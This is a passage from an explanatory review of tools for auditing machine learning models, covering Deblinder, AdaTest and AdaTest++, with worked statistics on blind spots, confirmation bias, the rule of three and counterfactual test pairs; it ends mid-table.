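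The practitioners' enthusiasm is only moderate evidence that the workflow is useful. They were imagining how they would use it, based on an audit of a model outside their own work, and no team had yet fixed a problem because of it. They also worried about making sense of large numbers of these open-ended reports, and the researchers themselves found dozens of reports hard to interpret.

### Grouping by meaning and by behaviour

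An investigator with many surprising cases has to decide which ones belong together. One option is to group them by what the model did. A confusion matrix, for example, is a table that counts how often a classifier gave each label to items of each true category. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* applies the same idea to several models run on the same inputs, grouping the inputs by which predictions match. Photographs that two detectors miss and a third gets right could form one set. A program can create such groups automatically, and they describe the models' behaviour exactly. But the investigator still has to examine the photographs to find out whether they have anything important in common.

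The other option is to group inputs by meaning, such as all photographs of people in hats, and then compare error rates between groups. Researchers used this method to show that gender classifiers did much worse on women of colour. People can understand and act on these groups, but someone must first record the relevant feature for every input. Programs such as Slice Finder automatically search tabular data for error-prone groups, but photographs rarely come with a table that records features such as thin frames.

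Deblinder, the tool that Cabrera and colleagues built in 2021, drew the features from failure reports instead. It turned hundreds of sentences into a map in four steps:

1. An algorithm extracts key phrases from the reports, such as "thin" or "rims".
2. Another algorithm turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of 300 numbers that places phrases with similar meanings close together.
3. A third algorithm flattens the 300 dimensions into two while trying to keep neighbouring phrases together.
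4. The tool prints each phrase at its position on the map, in larger and darker type if more reports contain it.

On the map for the glasses detector, "frames" and "lenses" appeared near each other, with "helmet" and "hat" in another area. Clicking on a phrase opened the reports and photographs linked to it. The developer could then add reports to a named hypothesis, which represented a possible blind spot. The map helped the developer see possible groups, but the developer decided which reports belonged together.

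Phrases can be close together on such a map but relate to different failures, because the embedding reflects how people use words and contains no information about the detector. "Thin rims" and "dark lenses" are close in meaning, but thin rims are hard to see, while dark lenses hide the eyes. Hair over the face also hides the eyes, yet a map based on word meanings would probably place it far from dark lenses. The most frequent phrases may also be the least informative. Some participants noticed that "glasses" appeared on the map, although it could describe nearly any photograph the detector had missed.

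Newer tools map more than the reporter's words. *Evalet* describes Policy Projector, which places a language model's input-output pairs on a two-dimensional map so people can explore common groups, classify them and set policies for the model's behaviour. Tools that cluster AI agent transcripts work similarly. Here too, a person has to examine a cluster's members to find out whether they share a failure or only a topic.

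### From a group of reports to a blind spot

Cabrera and colleagues define a systematic failure as a group of inputs with a shared, meaningful feature on which the model errs significantly more often than it does overall. Failure reports can't establish this on their own, because they describe only inputs that the model got wrong. For a group *G*, such as photographs with clear frames, Bayes' rule gives:

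Pr(error | *G*) = Pr(error) · Pr(*G* | error) / Pr(*G*)

The reports help estimate Pr(*G* | error), the share of errors that involve clear frames, but not Pr(*G*), the share of all photographs that show clear frames. Suppose the detector errs on 1% of photographs and 30% of those errors involve clear frames. If 30% of all photographs show clear frames, the error rate for them is also 1%, and there is no blind spot. If only 3% do, the error rate for them is 10%, even though the reports would look the same.

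The reporters' explanations may also be wrong. They might blame clear glasses frames for the detector's errors when the real cause is that people with clear frames happen to wear them low on the nose. Deblinder therefore let developers search Flickr for new photos and record how often the detector was right. Developers could also edit a photo, for instance by darkening a clear frame, and see whether the detector's output changed.

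Ten people with at least three years of machine learning experience tried Deblinder on 163 reports about a glasses detector that was over 99% accurate. Eight got their hypotheses from the map, and two already had their own. Seven proposed that the detector failed on thin, clear or missing rims, five suggested dark or tinted lenses, and four suggested covered eyes. The researchers took this overlap as a sign that the tool brings out the most common patterns in the reports. It does not show that the tool finds the detector's worst blind spots, because everyone saw the same reports with the most frequent phrases in the largest type. One participant did not realize at first that the reports covered only errors, a misunderstanding that can make a common complaint look like a blind spot.

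The researchers also tested whether the findings could help improve the detector. They retrained it with 673 extra images that focused on clear glasses and covered faces, and compared this with adding 644 ordinary images of people with and without glasses. The targeted images gave better results at almost every training set size, although the benefit shrank as the set grew. This is stronger evidence than the participants' approval because it measures the detector's performance. But the researchers added the images for both blind spots together, so the result doesn't confirm either hypothesis separately.

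The failures people find also depend on whether a tool helps them group cases or probe single ones. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, 60 non-experts each used one of three interfaces to look for gender bias in an image captioning model. Those who could mask parts of an image tested which visual details affected the caption. Those who could filter and organize captions found broader differences in how the captions described women and men. Auditors seem to need both activities, grouping captions to find a pattern and testing single images to investigate its cause. *Designing for Friction* (Mohammadzadeh, 2026) presents a more recent design that combines masking with a canvas for clustering and annotating images and captions, but the evidence for it so far is its designer's first-person account.

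### Categories that change during the work

Sorting cases changes a person's idea of the categories. Todd Kulesza and colleagues named this "concept evolution" in 2014, and Rastogi and colleagues note that it leads people to label similar items inconsistently. Suppose an auditor is sorting photographs into "face covered" and "face visible". At first, the auditor counts a face as visible if its fringe touches the eyebrows. After sixty photographs, the auditor notices that the detector often fails on faces with fringes and starts to count them as covered. The first sixty labels now follow a different rule from the rest, so any error rate for "face covered" mixes the two rules.

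The auditor can fix this by reviewing the earlier photographs, if the tool makes them easy to find. Postponing difficult decisions also helps, and AdaTest++ has a "Not Sure" label for this purpose. Forbidding the auditor to change the rule would make the labels consistent, but it would also discard what the auditor had learned about fringes.

Categories may also overlap or contain one another. One participant in the Deblinder study could not decide between "face is obstructed" and the narrower "hair is covering their face". Another started with a broad hypothesis and narrowed it when tests failed to confirm it. Deblinder treated blind spots as separate, but some participants wanted to nest them. How broad a category is matters because a developer who settles on "face is obstructed" will collect photographs of scarves and hands as well as hair, even if only hair causes the failure.

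Ready-made categories save investigators some of this work. In *fAIlureNotes*, designers draw boxes around the objects that a detector should find and label them. The tool pairs these boxes with the detector's own so that labels and positions agree as closely as possible. It classifies each result as a correct, false (wrongly labeled), missing or unnecessary detection. It also flags objects that the detector never learned to recognize. If a cooking pot is one of them, the designer can avoid testing better-lit pictures of it.

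Moore and colleagues compared *fAIlureNotes* with the documentation page and test window for the same detector on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. With *fAIlureNotes*, all ten participants wrote down groups of failures and ideas for handling them in the app. With the Hugging Face page, nobody wrote down either, though five described patterns aloud. Part of this difference comes from the canvas for saving and grouping failures, which the Hugging Face page lacked, so the study can't show how much the built-in categories contributed.

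Some designers also found the category labels confusing, and one wanted to tell the tool that a supposed error was not an error. More than half of the failures the tool recorded were unnecessary detections, meaning any object the detector found that the designer had not marked. A car in the background counts as one whether it would annoy a language learner or the designer just didn't bother to draw a box around it. Deng and colleagues had tried a ready-made list of harms in their early interviews for *WeAudit*. Two people looked only at the first few entries and based most of their prompts on them, and another worried that such a list would stifle people's creativity. The finished website instead offers randomly chosen examples and lets users create their own tags.

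## AdaTest and AdaTest++: an auditing tool built on both principles

AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg built at Microsoft Research in 2022, looks for new failures, whereas Deblinder starts from failures that people have already found. An assistant model writes test sentences, and the tool shows the person those that the target model most likely got wrong. A year later, Rastogi and colleagues, including Ribeiro, extended it into AdaTest++. They kept AdaTest's search method and changed how the person directs and tracks the search.

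### How AdaTest searches for failures

A test in AdaTest consists of an input and an expectation about the output. The expectation can specify the right label, such as "positive" for "This is so great!!", or only rule out a wrong one. It can also require the model to treat two inputs alike, such as "good" with and without a full stop. The target model's response determines the test's failure score. If the expectation is that a sentence is not negative, the score can be the probability the classifier assigns to "negative", with values near 1 indicating a clear failure and values near 0 a clear pass.

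Users keep their tests in a tree of folders called topics. Within a topic, the tool and the user repeat a testing loop:

1. AdaTest selects saved tests from the topic, seven by default, and lists them in a prompt for the assistant model. In the experiments this was OpenAI's GPT-3.
2. The assistant model continues the list with a new test. AdaTest samples many such continuations, typically 25 to 150 for each prompt.
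3. AdaTest runs the new tests on the target model and sorts them by failure score.
4. The user reads the few at the top, ignores the invalid ones, and files the good ones in the topic or in a new subtopic.
5. AdaTest draws on the enlarged topic for its next prompt.

In step 1, AdaTest steers the search by favouring tests with high failure scores. It puts the highest-scoring tests last because language models give more weight to the end of a prompt. To avoid returning to the same few failures, it also adds random noise to the scores, randomly skips a quarter of the tests, and penalizes tests similar to those already selected. It prompts for one new test at a time because the items in a long list tend to converge on a single subject.

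One user's session with a commercial sentiment classifier shows the effect. The user started from "This is not good", which the classifier gave a 0 probability of being positive, and then accepted a series of suggestions about food. The probability was 0.28 for a sentence saying that the pizza wasn't any good, 0.6 for a similar one about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". The user didn't have to guess in advance that this wording would mislead the classifier. The assistant model didn't have to be accurate, because the ranking came from the target model's outputs. The user still has to weed out invalid tests, here sentences that really are positive.

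AdaTest searches by moving from saved tests to similar ones, so it is unlikely to find a failure unlike any test in the tree. It can suggest names for new topics and fill an empty topic by using tests from neighbouring topics as examples, but the user still largely decides where the search begins.

### Fixing the model and testing it again

The testing loop sits inside a debugging loop, in which the user trains the target model further on the tests it failed and then runs the testing loop on the changed model. Ribeiro and Lundberg consider the retest critical because a fix often overcorrects. For example, after they trained a sentiment model on neutral sentences about immigration that it had labelled negative, it labelled almost every sentence about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". New tests revealed this, and another round of training corrected both errors.

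They compared this procedure with training on examples from CheckList, an earlier testing tool in which users write sentence templates and fill the gaps from lists of words. The comparison covered six topics in sentiment analysis and six in detecting duplicate questions. Repairing a topic with AdaTest took three or four rounds and about 40 to 55 tests on average. In the vast majority of cases, this fixed the topic and some others without breaking any. Training on the CheckList examples often broke other topics. On a separate set of difficult question pairs, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 53.8% after training on the AdaTest tests and fell to 32.9% after training on the CheckList examples. On ordinary question pairs, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with either set.

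Microsoft also reports a case from practice, in which a team had spent three months on a model that finds to-do items in meeting notes. The model reached an F1 score of 0.66 on new data. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of real items the model finds, and its maximum is 1. After four hours with AdaTest, the team's model scored 0.77. This was a single team, and nobody tested what four more hours with its old methods would have achieved. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) reports that a later tool, CoDev, revealed more bugs than AdaTest and fixed them with less interference between repairs.

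### How many more failures people found

Ribeiro and Lundberg gave ten people with a background in machine learning eight minutes per task to find failures in a sentiment classifier or a text-completion model. Each task began with four tests that the model passed. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Someone found fewer with AdaTest in only one case, where the difference was a single test. The count excluded invalid tests and near-duplicates, which could easily have inflated the result for a tool that generates variations.

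The 24 progressive and conservative participants who tested the moderation model had no technical background. They first used an interface that updated the model's prediction with every keystroke, then AdaTest, where they found ten times as many failures per minute. Since AdaTest always came second, practice may have helped, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain at most a 2.5-fold gain, which would leave about a fourfold gain for the tool.

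These comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from the loop and how much from having a machine write the tests. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to separating the two. Its tool, AdaVision, applies the same loop to vision models, but retrieves photographs from a collection of about five billion instead of generating them. Forty people each used the full tool in one round and a version without the adaptive features in another. They found close to twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of them found at least two distinct bugs with it, and one did with the reduced version.

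The reduced version lacked suggestions for new topics, automatic pass and fail predictions, and searches based on earlier failures. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied only the searches, and those based on earlier failures still found more failures. This suggests that the adaptive loop helps on its own, but the tasks differ too much to tell how much of AdaTest's fivefold gain comes from it.

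### What Rastogi and colleagues changed

Rastogi and colleagues objected that AdaTest depends on the user's ingenuity to get started and then quickly takes over. After supplying a few examples, the user mostly accepts or rejects the assistant model's suggestions. The team derived three changes from earlier research on human-computer interaction.

The first was a text box for requests in plain language, such as "Write sentences about friendship". In AdaTest, an auditor interested in friendship first had to write several sentences about it by hand. Auditors can also use the box to ask for kinds of people or situations that the assistant model rarely brings up unprompted. AdaTest++ still offers the original way of generating similar tests.

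AdaTest++ also keeps the whole topic tree on the screen at all times, with the number of passing tests in green and failing tests in red for each topic. AdaTest already had folders and subfolders, but users browsed them one level at a time, as in a file manager. With the full tree, an auditor can see, for example, that "Religion" has twenty tests and "Age" has two, and that most of the failures so far are under "Profession".

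The remaining change was to add a "Not Sure" label to AdaTest's "Pass" and "Fail". AdaTest++ moves all tests with this label to a separate folder, where the auditor can compare them later and perhaps settle on a rule.

### Turning experts' habits into templates

A text box is only useful to people who know what to ask for, so Rastogi and colleagues studied what experienced auditors ask for. They had the six researchers on algorithmic harm, all with more than seven years of experience, think aloud while using a prototype. Each researcher spent 20 minutes looking for failures from scratch and another 20 building on failures the tool already contained. Three audited a general sentiment classifier, and three audited one for employee reviews.

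One strategy was to start from prior knowledge of language models or the subject. A researcher asked for a list of controversial topics from Reddit, then for sarcastic film reviews and stereotypes about religion. Another asked for clearly positive and negative statements, found no failures, and made the task harder by changing "clear positive" to "slightly positive". In the employee-review task, one researcher asked for positive sentences written on behalf of a new hire.

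The other strategy was to start from an observed failure, guess its cause and test the guess. The researcher who found the wedding sentence did this, as did one who noticed that the classifier seemed to label sentences containing the word "too" as negative.

Rastogi and colleagues turned these habits into five templates, which users could pick from a menu and edit. The two film-review examples in the table come from *Supporting Human-LLM collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, 2023), a short summary of the project.

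| Template, with the parts to fill in shown in brackets | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Write a test that is [type or style] and refers to [feature] | "Write a movie review that is sarcastic and negative and refers to the cinematography" | Exploring one kind of input |
| Write a test using the phrase [phrase] that is [type or style], such as [example] | "Write a sentence using the phrase 'religious people' that shows bias against Mormons" | Following up a particular wording, or a style that is hard to describe without an example |
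| Write a test using the template [sentence with gaps], such as [example] | "the movie was as {positive adjective} as {something unpleasant or boring}", with watching paint dry as the example | Testing a hypothesis about a sentence pattern |
| Write tests similar to the selected tests | The auditor selects three sentences that turn from happy to sad and leaves out the rest of the folder | Pursuing one pattern among several |
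| Give a list of the different types of tests in [subject area] | "Give me a list of ethnicities" | Finding topics the auditor had not thought of |

The template with gaps comes closest to a controlled experiment, since the auditor fixes most of the sentence and lets the assistant model vary the rest. For the wedding hypothesis, an auditor could fix the word "but" and ask for a happy event before it and a disappointment after it. Auditors can also learn what the assistant model treats as similar by changing which saved tests it imitates and comparing the results.

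The templates reflect the work of six researchers, who all studied bias and harm and were testing how a classifier labels short texts. Someone auditing a chatbot over long conversations would probably need other templates.

### The study with six practitioners

Rastogi and colleagues then gave the finished tool to six people from a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers. All had used language models, but their experience of developing or researching machine learning ranged from none to more than five years. Each watched a ten-minute video, practised for five minutes and then audited a model alone for 30 minutes while thinking aloud.

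Three of them audited a commercial sentiment classifier from Microsoft's Azure service for bias against social groups. They started with 13 topics, such as age, ability and body type, and with examples of failures, such as the classifier labelling "I am a garbage collector" as negative. The other three audited a question-answering bot running on GPT-3, looking for answers that were very likely false. They had two examples, including the bot's answer that psychiatrists don't need licences.

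| Average per participant | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| Saved tests labelled "Fail" | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Saved tests labelled "Pass" | 24 | 21.3 |
| Saved tests labelled "Not Sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Topics and subtopics created | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Failures the participant wrote by hand | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Failures from AdaTest's original mechanism | 11.6 | 5 |
| Failures from the new templates | 10.1 | 7.3 |

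Rastogi and colleagues report 1.67 tests a minute, about half of which (0.83 a minute) were failures. The averages in the table give 0.79 failures a minute instead. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models fail in general, because the participants were searching for failures and two of them didn't save arithmetic questions that the bot answered correctly.

By the researchers' count, the assistant model generated most of the failing tests, 80% for the classifier and 64% for the bot. The templates directly produced 37% in both tasks. That is a large share for a feature participants had just learned to use, and it excludes failures they found by building on an idea from a template. In the classifier audit, however, AdaTest's original mechanism produced more failures than the templates did.

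Together the participants created 27 topics, 26 of them distinct. Some of the failures were unmistakable. The bot invented restaurants in Seattle and details about car brands that don't exist. When a participant asked it to prove that the Earth is round, it replied that there was no scientific proof. The classifier labelled "He was born into a wealthy family" positive and the same sentence with "poor" negative. Rastogi and colleagues say earlier research had under-reported some of the failures, such as those involving Catholicism, abortion and gun control.

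Other entries are more doubtful. The paper lists the bot's opinions that Radiohead is probably the best band and that eggs are the best breakfast as allocational harms, in which a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, but it is hard to see what these answers distribute. The table counts a test as a failure when the participant labelled it as one, so the totals depend on how each participant understood the task.

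Some of these problems appeared in the "Not Sure" folder. One participant told the bot that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, and asked for 4 times 8. The bot answered 32, which is correct arithmetic but doesn't follow the pattern in the question. Another case was a question about whether iPhones or Android phones are better. Developers can treat such cases as a list of decisions they still have to make about what the bot should do.

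### From test to hypothesis and back

People auditing the bot more often worked from tests towards hypotheses. They began with whatever was at hand. One saw a child's mathematics textbook nearby and typed in simple sums, and another asked about restaurants, as if using a search engine. As the session went on, more of their ideas came from the assistant model's suggestions. One participant noticed a test in which the bot just repeated the question, and made a new folder for this behaviour. While generating tests for a different topic, the participant found more examples and added them to the folder.

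People auditing the classifier more often worked in the other direction. Rastogi and colleagues suggest this is because these participants had 13 topics from the start. One participant came to believe that the classifier wrongly labels any explanation of a stigmatized situation as negative. This participant asked for sentences that explain a situation and mention someone's criminal history, which produced eight failures, and then adapted the request to religion. Another had seen the classifier label a sentence about helping homeless people as negative, and tried the same idea in the topic of IT work with "He teaches programming to homeless kids".

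Some participants combined the two directions. They sent a request based on a current hypothesis, checked whether the results fitted it, and looked for anything odd in them that suggested a new hypothesis. For example, the participant who suspected that the bot produced false proofs used the template with gaps to request proofs of things known to be true and then of things known to be false. To check the bot's arithmetic, the same person kept adding "+ 5" to a sum until the bot got it wrong. This test shows how long a sum the bot can manage, but because it ends only when the bot makes an error, it can't provide evidence against the idea that the bot is bad at arithmetic. Rastogi and colleagues saw signs of confirmation bias in other requests too.

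Even with the tool, some participants couldn't turn a hunch into a request, so they wrote tests by hand. One wanted neutral, factual sentences that would reveal a bias against Mormons, and said, "I just don't know how to phrase it." Participants also found it hard to decide when they had enough evidence to move on.

Participants also had trouble sorting failures into folders. They tended to sort the bot's failures by behaviour, with folders such as "Model cannot do Math", and the classifier's failures by meaning, with folders such as "Catholic" and "Islam". Some saw several reasonable ways to divide a folder and spent time choosing between them, and others gave up. One of the six experts had said that both kinds of grouping matter, but a single folder tree can't easily hold both.

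### Is AdaTest++ better than AdaTest?

The study supports the claim that people new to AdaTest++ can use it to find varied failures within half an hour. It had no control group, so nobody knows what the same six people would have found with AdaTest or a plain text box. The paper's conclusion that the study "validated the effectiveness" of AdaTest++ is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

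Rastogi and colleagues compare their rate of 0.83 failures a minute with earlier studies, which found 0.2 to 0.5 with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with AdaTest. Their rate is towards the lower end of the range for AdaTest, the tool they set out to improve. They point out that the earlier set-ups were simpler, because users had a specific topic and a set of starting tests. This is a reasonable explanation for the bot, where participants had to find their own topics and reached about 0.65 failures a minute. It is less convincing for the classifier, where they had 13 topics, some of which already contained tests, and reached about 0.92. The models, tasks and session lengths also differed between studies, so the comparison can't show whether AdaTest++ improves on AdaTest's rate.

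The study also didn't isolate the effect of any single component. Participants rated most of the new features very useful and the templates somewhat less so, but ratings don't show which features changed the outcome. Participants wrote more tests themselves in the first half of the session and used the templates more in the second. Rastogi and colleagues take this as a sign of growing skill, but it could also mean that participants had run out of their own ideas.

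The tree and the "Not Sure" label are meant to help people understand a model. Failure counts measure this only indirectly, because someone can collect thirty failures without understanding any of them. Asking participants after the audit to predict how the model would respond to new sentences would be a more direct test.

Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe their qualitative studies as a first step in exploring the design, say that it is hard to validate an auditing tool with such studies, and call for quantitative research on the benefit of each component. They add that auditors in practice would have more time to reflect. The approach was reasonable for exploratory work, since thinking aloud revealed that people had trouble phrasing requests and sorting failures, which a count of failures would have missed.

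### What later studies have tested

The audited models are long out of date. GPT-3 was the newest GPT model at the time of the research, so the particular failures and the rate of finding them are weak evidence about current models. Better assistant models should follow requests more reliably, which would reduce some of the trouble with phrasing, but better target models have fewer obvious failures to find. The account of how people search may stay relevant longer, and several later studies have tested parts of it with comparison conditions.

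*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) presents Weaver, a tool meant to help testers choose topics, which is also the purpose of the template that asks for a list. Weaver uses a language model to map concepts related to a subject, then recommends a varied selection of them. Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT could identify a text's stance on feminism or climate change. Each used Weaver for one subject and a version of AdaTest rebuilt in the same interface for the other. With Weaver, they identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these covered 47.7% more clusters of related concepts. But they found about 11 failures in 25 minutes with either tool.

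Weaver's users covered more concepts partly because they could select them from a list, while the others had to think of them. The equal number of failures is more informative. Yang and colleagues expect that people without Weaver would run out of ideas in a longer session, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a tool can widen a search without making it faster in the first half-hour, and the unremarkable failure rate of AdaTest++ would be weak evidence against its new features. Weaver's users also rarely explored some concepts that the others came up with by themselves, such as women in science and technology, possibly because they kept to the tool's suggestions.

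The experiment with *Vipera* separated two kinds of help that AdaTest++ had combined, a visible structure and suggestions from a language model. The structure was a tree of criteria, with charts of how many images met each one. The 24 participants audited an image generator with the full tool and with three reduced versions. With both kinds of help, they explored more prompts, images and criteria than with neither, and reported less workload on average. This supports having both, at least for images, where keeping track of everything worth checking is harder than in a list of short sentences.

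*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, gives the assistant a bigger role. In it, 71 students tried to make a shopping chatbot fail, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. The AI tools suggested messages, flagged possible failures, and drafted reports. With help, the average success rate per message rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average number of kinds of attack each student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. As a group, though, the students tried every kind of attack both with and without help.

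The students decided what counted as a success, so some of the increase may come from changes in their judgment rather than better attacks. The program flagged 275 of 310 replies, and in 96% of those cases the student entered the same failure category as the program. Students counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful, so they didn't treat every flag as a success, but they submitted 150 of 160 draft reports unchanged. Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people material to reason with and help that does part of the reasoning for them. AdaTest++ mostly gives material, because its assistant model proposes tests and topics but the person still has to decide whether each saved test is a failure.

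## Testing a hypothesis about a model

Failures that fit a hypothesis about a model are evidence for it only if they would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. An auditor can't judge that from the failures alone. A tool can help by making it easy to run comparisons with other cases and by keeping results that don't fit the hypothesis.

### Two one-sided searches

Rastogi and colleagues saw confirmation bias in two of the audits that people carried out with AdaTest++. In one, a participant suspected that the sentiment classifier was biased against Mormons and asked the assistant model for sentences that show bias against them. A classifier that treated every group alike would still label most of these sentences "negative", because they are hostile. Rastogi and colleagues say the participant should also have looked at unbiased sentences about Mormons. A full comparison has four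 parts:

| | Names Mormons | Names no religious group |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile sentence | "Negative" is correct | "Negative" is correct |
| Neutral sentence | "Negative" is a mistake, perhaps caused by the name | "Negative" is a mistake with another cause |

The participant's request covered only hostile sentences about Mormons, but the hypothesis concerns the difference between the two kinds of neutral sentence.

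In the other case, two participants looked for simple arithmetic questions that the question-answering bot got wrong, and neither saved the ones it got right. Suppose someone asks thirty such questions and the bot gets six wrong. Saving only those six would make it look as if the bot can't do arithmetic at all, although it was right 80% of the time. The correct answers might also have shown how the sums it can do differ from those it can't, for example in length. A tool can prevent this by recording every test automatically and letting the person choose only which ones to highlight.

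Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. The participants were told to find failures, so those who ignored correct answers were following instructions. The participant who investigated bias against Mormons also had trouble wording a request for neutral sentences, which may explain the one-sided request.

### How much a result should count

Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds, which compare a hypothesis *H* with its negation:

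Pr(*H* | *E*) / Pr(not *H* | *E*) = [Pr(*H*) / Pr(not *H*)] × [Pr(*E* | *H*) / Pr(*E* | not *H*)]

The left side gives the odds after seeing the evidence *E*, and the first bracket gives the odds before. The last bracket is the weight of the evidence, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A weight above 1 supports the hypothesis, a weight below 1 counts against it, and a weight of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The hostile sentences about Mormons have a weight close to 1, since a biased classifier and a fair one would both label them "negative".

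Here is an example with invented numbers. A classifier mislabels 8 of 10 neutral sentences that name a group. The hypothesis is that the name raises the failure rate to 80%. If the name makes no difference, these sentences should fail as often as matched sentences without it. The auditor tests ten matched sentences, and 7 of them also fail. Taking 70% as their true failure rate, the weight of the evidence is:

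(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.7⁸ × 0.3²) ≈ 1.3

An auditor who gave the hypothesis a 20% chance beforehand should now give it about 24%. If only 2 of the 10 matched sentences had failed, the weight would have been 4,096, and the auditor could be almost certain of the hypothesis.

That second figure is too high, because ten matched sentences give only a rough estimate of their failure rate. A more careful calculation starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then allows the two groups separate rates if the hypothesis is true and one shared rate if it is false. This lowers the weight from 4,096 to about 16. For 8 failures against 7, the weight drops from 1.3 to about 0.5, which counts slightly against the hypothesis.

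Weights from independent results multiply, so three results with a weight of 3 each make the odds 27 times as high. But results from fifty near-copies of one sentence are not independent, and together they may deserve little more weight than the original result. An auditor shouldn't count the observation that suggested a hypothesis as a test of it. For example, the wedding sentence can't test the idea that the classifier fails on sentences that turn from happy to sad, because the researcher devised that idea to explain the wedding sentence.

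### When a model passes every test

Another participant in the AdaTest++ study believed the bot usually answered broad travel questions correctly. To check, they asked for questions about the most popular activities in places such as San Francisco, Paris and "mountain villages". Correct answers support this hypothesis, so the participant needed to know how many would be enough.

If a model fails on a proportion *p* of questions, it will pass *n* independent random tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

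*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a model passes all of *n* random tests, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one set of *n* tests in twenty would contain no failures. Thirty passes with no failures put the rate below about 10%, and 300 put it below about 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

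The rule requires tests drawn at random from all the inputs that the claim covers, such as every travel question users will send. Tests chosen by an assistant model don't meet this condition. Suppose the assistant model produces 300 travel questions by wording each of 30 questions in ten ways, and the wording never affects whether the bot is right. The auditor then has only 30 independent tests, so the limit is 10% instead of 1%. The assistant model may also favour famous cities, which the bot probably knows best.

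AdaTest's search has the opposite tendency, because it favours likely failures. A search that finds no failures is reassuring, but no one can estimate a failure rate from it without knowing how good the search was.

An auditor who needs a failure rate can use the assistant model to find a weak area and then test a random sample of real users' questions from that area. If there are no real questions yet, a program can build questions by picking randomly from a long list of places and question types. The rule of three then applies to the questions the program can build, which may differ from those users will ask.

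### Changing one thing at a time

AdaTest++ lets people edit a test and see how the target model's output changes. Rastogi and colleagues compare this to the counterfactual analysis in the What-If Tool, which James Wexler and colleagues presented in 2019. Users of the What-If Tool can change one feature of an example, such as a loan applicant's age, and see whether the model's prediction changes. They can also find the most similar example that received a different prediction. Researchers who study AI agents do something similar when they change one detail and rerun an agent from a saved point.

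With a text classifier, an auditor can write pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature of interest, such as "The Mormon family moved in on Tuesday" and "The Lutheran family moved in on Tuesday". Imagine that an auditor runs forty pairs, again with invented numbers:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both labels correct | 20 |
| Both labels wrong | 12 |
| Only the "Mormon" sentence wrong | 7 |
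| Only the "Lutheran" sentence wrong | 1 |

Only the last eight pairs can show a difference between the two names. If the name made no difference, each of the eight would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of seven or more going against the "Mormon" sentence would then be 9/256, or about 3.5%.

This calculation works only if the auditor chooses the pairs before seeing any outputs. Someone who starts with failed "Mormon" sentences and edits them will never find a pair in which only the edited sentence fails, so every difference will appear to confirm the hypothesis. A tool that offers to edit failing tests should therefore also offer to edit passing ones.

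An edit may also change more than the auditor intended. For example, the classifier's opposite labels for being born into a wealthy family and a poor one could reflect bias against poor people or only the unpleasant associations of the word "poor". One participant in the AdaTest++ study found that the classifier gave a negative label to a sentence about Democrats favouring gun control and abortion, and to another about Republicans opposing abortion and wanting lower taxes. These sentences differ in both party and policy, so an auditor can't tell from the labels how the classifier treats either party. Swapping the party names while keeping the policies would be a better test, though it would make the sentences false.

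Templates allow the same kind of control over many sentences at once. One of the experts wanted to test for bias based on people's jobs, using a template with gaps for a pronoun and a profession. It would produce sentences such as "He was a teacher" and "They were a physicist". If the model fails only on the second, the cause could be the pronoun, the profession or the combination. To find out, a tool can test every pronoun with every profession. Three pronouns and twenty professions make just sixty sentences.

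Another expert's template, for sentences that turn from happy to sad, had a similar gap. The expert kept "The employee gives their best effort but" fixed and asked the assistant model to add a slightly negative remark. An auditor can't tell from failures on these sentences whether the happy beginning matters, because every sentence has one. The auditor would also need to test the same endings after neutral beginnings.

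### Asking for counterexamples

A tool could include a button that requests tests likely to prove the current hypothesis wrong. Psychological research suggests that this would help somewhat. In experiments that Peter Wason began around 1960, people were told that 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and had to work out what the rule was. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried sequences such as 8, 10, 12. These also followed the real rule, which was just that the numbers must increase. A sequence such as 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the guessed rule but follows the real one.

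Sprafka (1973), in *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization on Certain Aspects of Medical Problem Solving*, reviews this research and notes that investigators tried several ways of getting people to invent counterexamples or a different rule, which worked partially at best. An assistant model removes part of the difficulty, since the person can ask it for counterexamples instead of having to think of them.

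When an auditor suspects that a model fails on a certain kind of input, the counterexamples are often tests that the model passes. AdaTest makes failures easy to find by listing likely ones first, but this ranking also hides the passing tests that the auditor needs to judge the hypothesis. Suppose an auditor asks for 100 sentences that turn from happy to sad and the classifier mislabels 10. The first seven on the list may all be failures, so if the auditor reads only those, a 10% failure rate will look like 100%. A tool could show the failure rate for the whole batch, or mix a few randomly chosen tests into the top of the list.

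### Comparing rival explanations

Rastogi and colleagues call for tools that help people test counter-hypotheses. One way to do this is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, in which intelligence analysts use a grid to compare each piece of evidence with several explanations. The grid below applies this method to the wedding sentence and shows whether the classifier should pass or fail each test under each of three explanations.

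| Test sentence | "Married" outweighs everything else | Negation misleads the classifier | Sentences that turn from happy to sad mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
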